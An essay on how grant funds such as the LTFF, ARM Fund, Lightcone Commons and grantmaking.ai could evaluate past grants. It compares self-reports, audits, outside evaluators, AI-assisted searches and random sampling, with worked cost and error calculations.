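In the 2024 discussion of the $100,000 video game, several commenters suggested ways to make evaluation cheap enough for a small fund. One proposed that the fund automatically email every grantee a form showing what they had written in their application, and ask how well they had achieved it. Staff would audit random replies to encourage honesty. Another wanted to spend about 2% of the grant money on an outside evaluator. For a fund giving away $1 million a year, that comes to $60,000 for three years of grants, which the commenter thought would buy four to six months of a very competent person's time. Ozzie Gooen guessed that 2 to 8% of the budget was reasonable, but said funders often don't seem very interested in paying for evaluation.

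### What the proposals would cost

If five months is about 750 hours, the outside evaluator would earn $80 an hour. At the LTFF's average grant size, $3 million is about 70 grants, so the evaluator would have more than ten hours for each one.

The LTFF usually gave away much more than $1 million a year, but the evaluation budget would have grown with its grantmaking. At $80 an hour, a four-hour check on all of its roughly 820 grants would have cost about $262,000, or less than 1% of the $35 million it spent. So money probably wasn't the main obstacle. Finding a good enough evaluator is harder, and EA Funds was unhappy with the outside evaluations it had commissioned.

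The table compares four methods for the 263 grants the fund made in the year to March 2023.

| Method | Approximate cost | Main distortion | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form for every grantee, with one in ten audited for four hours | 126 hours | Some grantees don't reply and others exaggerate | Whether grantees did the work |
| Outside evaluator paid 2% of grant money | $182,000, or nearly nine hours a grant | The evaluator's own views about what is valuable | Whether the work was done, and a rough idea of its value |
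| Written prediction for every grant | 44 hours, plus the cost of checking | Managers may predict easy things | Whether the managers' expectations were realistic |
| AI search for outputs | Computing costs, plus time to check a sample | Unpublished work is missing | What grantees have made public |

A commenter who distrusted self-assessment preferred even a cursory outside check for any evidence that each project had happened. The evaluator could save time by skipping small grants. This would still show where most of the money went, but it could miss large successes. Manifund, for example, counts its $2,500 grant to Neuronpedia among its best.

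Predictions take little work to record, but the fund needs one of the other methods to find out whether they came true. They are also more useful in large numbers. If a manager gives each of 60 grants a 30% chance of producing a widely used result, about 18 should do so, and only six successes would be strong evidence of overconfidence. With only ten grants, there is a 15% chance of one success or none even if the manager's forecasts are exactly right. One commenter also wanted funds to label their hits-based grants in advance, so that nobody could later excuse an ordinary failure as a bold gamble.

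### What grantees put on a form

The random audits may not deter much exaggeration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grantee can raise their chance of renewal from 30% to 50% by exaggerating. If the fund audits one form in ten and refuses anyone it catches, a grantee who exaggerates still has a 45% chance. The fund would have to audit 40% of the forms to remove the advantage. It would do better to check everyone who reapplies and audit a random few of the others, who have less to gain. The fund could also use those audits to estimate how far to discount the forms it hasn't checked.

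Scott Alexander has used a form like this, though without audits. For *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (Alexander 2025), he collected news of 73 grants that had cost about $3 million in total. He recorded no reply or update from the grantee for 13 of the 40 grants in the first round, announced in late 2021, and for 4 of the 33 in the second, announced in early 2024. Waiting longer gives results time to appear but may also reduce replies. In this case, many grantees said the request had gone to their spam folders, and those in the first round may have felt that an earlier update in 2022 was enough.

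Failing to send an update wasn't a reliable sign that a grantee had failed. The Good Science Project, which works to improve federal science funding in the United States, sent no update, but Alexander named it among the advocacy groups that had impressed him most. He could find nothing about two other grantees that sent no update. A fund could deal with this by choosing a few such grantees at random and following up thoroughly, by telephone or through their referees.

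Even a full reply often left Alexander unsure how much good a grant had done. One group had published a survey of attitudes to medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He thought the paper was great but couldn't easily measure its effects. Another grantee campaigned for a new voting system in Seattle. The proposal failed, but it prompted the city council to put forward a rival reform, which passed. Alexander didn't know whether to call this a success.

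He was also wary of lobbyists, his own favourites, because they may be better than scientists at making themselves sound successful. An audit could confirm that a lobbyist met a minister or helped draft a bill, but it would be much harder to show that the law would otherwise have been different.

### AI-assisted searches

AI agents can search for the results of every grant a fund has made, including papers, software and job changes. They can also check whether later researchers used a grantee's method or only cited it, a check that part-time managers seldom have time to do.

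Alexander tried a small version of this for a grantee developing a gel to heal the brain after strokes. The team hadn't replied, and he couldn't tell what its many publications meant for patients. He asked o3, an AI model from OpenAI, for a summary, which he found helpful. According to the summary, the team seemed to be a couple of years from applying to test the gel in people, which he considered an average pace for such a device. Using o3 replaced part of a specialist's work, but Alexander would have needed a specialist to check the quality of the summary.

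Universities have begun to use AI in choosing grants. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes an effort to use it on dozens of letters of intent, which are short preliminary proposals. Ordinary chatbots examined the letters to inconsistent depth, lost focus and didn't give answers that helped with ranking. The Stanford team therefore built a system of specialised AI agents, kept human reviewers in the process and let applicants opt out. Judging finished work is a different task, but inconsistent depth would be just as harmful there. If an AI agent searches harder for some grantees than others, the fund may mistake the difference in effort for a difference in results.

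The larger problem is missing information. Sempere found that some grantees had unpublished work, which a better search engine wouldn't have found. An outsider also wouldn't know the names of the 52 grantees who asked Bergal and colleagues not to report their grants publicly, so couldn't search for their work. The fund would get much better answers than an outsider could if it gave an AI agent its private progress reports, preferably with the grantees' permission.

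A fund can measure the remaining errors by checking a sample by hand. Suppose an AI search finds finished work for half of the 820 grants. The fund picks 20 grants from each half and contacts the grantees. It confirms 18 of the 20 that the search marked as finished, but learns that 6 of the 20 with nothing online had also finished. The corrected completion rate is

$$0.5 \times \frac{18}{20} + 0.5 \times \frac{6}{20} = 60\%$$

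instead of the 50% that the search suggested. The AI search also makes the sample more informative. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with 15 for a plain random sample of 40.

In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026), who leads development of this new funding platform, imagines AI assistants that continuously update each grantee's public profile with progress and milestones. This would help with forgotten and late updates. But if the assistant works for the grantee, its updates are still the grantee's own account, and somebody else has to check them. Brooks also lists popularity contests and attempts to game the platform among the risks.

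### A random sample of the LTFF's grants

Suppose an evaluator picks 40 of the LTFF's 820 grants at random, investigates each one properly and finds that 40% succeeded. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{40}} \approx 0.15$$

so the success rate for the whole fund is probably between 25% and 55%. That is imprecise, and it leaves open whether more than half of the grants worked out. But it would make a success rate as low as 10% or as high as 70% very unlikely. At four hours a grant it would take 160 hours.

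The sample is much less useful for finding rare, large successes. If 8 of the 820 grants were large successes, the chance that a sample of 40 includes at least one is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{812}{40}}{\binom{820}{40}} \approx 33\%$$

The table shows how both figures change with the size of the sample, again assuming a 40% success rate.

| Grants sampled | Hours, at four a grant | Margin of error for the success rate | Chance of including a large success |
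|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 21 points | 18% |
| 40 | 160 | 15 points | 33% |
| 100 | 400 | 9 points | 65% |
| 200 | 800 | 6 points | 89% |

Including one large success in the sample wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the eight large successes were worth $10 million each, another 320 grants were worth $60,000 each, and the rest were worth nothing. The fund's grants would be worth about $99 million in total. An evaluator who samples 40 grants and multiplies their average value by the total number of grants will usually find no large success and estimate about $19 million. With one large success in the sample, the estimate would be about $224 million, and no sample of 40 would give an estimate close to the true total.

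Alexander had a similar problem when he tried to value his whole programme. He estimated that start-ups from his grants were worth about $50 million, and that a typical early investor would own about 5% of that, or $2.5 million. Only a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be start-ups, so he valued the charitable grants at $10 million, assuming they had done equally well. He treated this as a sanity check, partly because much of the start-up value came from one company. A random sample of his grants would probably have missed that company.

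The solution is to look for the large successes separately. An evaluator could ask the fund's managers, its grantees and other funders to nominate candidates, add anything promising from an AI search of all 820 grants, and investigate the best 30 in depth. They would then take a random sample of 40 from the grants that didn't turn out to be large successes. In the example, the eight large successes count once each, for a total of $80 million, and the other 812 grants are estimated from the sample to be worth about $19 million, give or take $7 million. The total is close to the true $99 million.

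If each of the 30 candidates took 20 hours and each of the 40 sampled grants took four, the work would take 760 hours. At $80 an hour, it would cost about $61,000, which is almost exactly what the commenter suggested paying an outside evaluator and less than 0.2% of what the LTFF gave away.

The evaluator might still miss a large success, but comparing two separate searches would help estimate how many were missed. Suppose the managers nominate six large successes, the AI search finds five, and four are on both lists. The standard estimate of the total is $6 \times 5 / 4 = 7.5$, close to the seven on the combined lists. The estimate will be too low if both searches overlook the same obscure projects, as they easily could. The evaluator should look just as hard for grants that did serious harm. These are also rare, and searching only for successes would make the fund look better than it was.

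Sampling cannot determine how much a large success is worth. If the evaluator values each of the eight large successes at $5 million instead of $10 million, the total falls by $40 million, far more than the sample's margin of error. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much about the value of a new research field or a popular video series, though they would probably agree much more closely on how many grantees had finished their work.

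### What newer funds and platforms have adopted

Among the newer funders, grantmaking.ai has the most definite follow-up rule. In mid-2026 it opened a $1 million round of grants worth $5,000 to $50,000 each. According to its announcement, *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), grantees commit to brief, public updates every quarter for as long as the project lasts. Manifund, which distributes the money, lists the same commitment. The LTFF's reports were private and came every six months, so outsiders should be able to notice a stalled project more easily on grantmaking.ai. But since the commitment ends with the project, readers will learn little from the updates about whether anybody used the results.

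The round also set aside $100,000 as regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on applications. This rewards good reasoning before anyone knows which projects worked. One reader suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately before they saw each other's. The team replied that it had considered hiding reviews and scores but decided against it for this round. If reviewers copy one another, it will be harder to tell later whose judgement was good.

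The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), where some former LTFF managers still make grants, scores applications from −5 to +5, as the LTFF did. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, it approves a grant if the managers' average score passes a threshold, likely between 2.5 and 3. The published procedure ends when the grantee signs the paperwork and has no step for checking results.

This is a little odd because the ARM Fund says it makes some grants partly to learn from them. Its example is the LTFF's first grant to Robert Miles, which tested whether explanatory videos could be useful at a time when other funders were sceptical. A fund learns from a grant only if somebody looks at what happened, and the scores would make it easier to compare the results with what the managers expected.

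At Lightcone Commons, evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3%. On a $20 million round, fees would be up to $1 million, though large funders pay less and Lightcone waived the fees on the LTFF's money. The commenter wanted to spend the same 2% share on checking old grants, but here it pays evaluators to recommend new ones, whether or not the projects succeed. Setting aside a tenth of the fees would provide up to $100,000 a round for checking past grants.

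Lightcone Commons has a way to test some early decisions. Funders can give a person, called a direct grantor, a budget for making quick grants between rounds. If the grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round also awards it money, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget. Lightcone also encourages funders to give more to grantors whose grants later get high ratings. The repayment is a quick check, but because rounds are planned every three months, it mostly shows whether other evaluators liked the same project. The launch post describes no reporting or evaluation after a grant is paid.

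EA Funds didn't say in its launch announcement how often the Transformative AI Fund's grantees must report. The fund could afford a serious version of the impact assessment it has promised. Two per cent of its $1 million in seed money would buy 250 hours of evaluation at $80 an hour, or 12.5 hours for each of 20 grants.

### Choosing a method for each decision

A manager deciding whether to renew one grant should read the grantee's work and perhaps talk to somebody who has used it. The average success rate of 40 other grantees adds very little to that decision.

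A fund that wants to improve its selection needs a larger sample than the one above, because it has to compare groups. If it divides 40 grants into four types of ten, each type's success rate has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. With 100 career-change stipends and 100 research grants, the difference between the two success rates would have a margin of error of about 14 points. The fund would also want to sample grants with high and low scores, to see whether the scores predict success.

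A fund could learn even more from applicants it narrowly rejected. At the ARM Fund, for example, people who scored just below the threshold are probably similar to those who scored just above it. If 60% of the funded group and 55% of the rejected group were working in AI safety two years later, the grants may have made little difference to their careers. This comparison would need a hundred or more people on each side to be at all precise, and some of the rejected applicants would have found money elsewhere. But it gives some evidence of what would have happened without the grants, which a review of successful applications can't.

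Donors deciding whether to support a fund need both the random sample and the search for large successes, preferably from somebody the fund doesn't employ. The sample alone could make a very good hits-based fund look mediocre, and nearly any fund can look good if donors see only a list of its hits.

Choosing among grantmakers is harder. Suppose two regrantors with true success rates of 60% and 40% each make 15 grants. The weaker one will do at least as well by luck only about one time in six, so a funder can tell them apart fairly quickly by counting ordinary successes. But if the main difference is that one finds large successes twice as often, 15 grants each will provide almost no evidence of it. Funders then have to rely partly on the grantmakers' reasoning, as they do at Lightcone Commons. It suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations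 and watching debates.

Two of the Lightcone Commons evaluators, Parikh and Habryka, were LTFF managers for years. A review of the LTFF's old grants, sorted by who recommended them, would give those funders some results to consider alongside the arguments.
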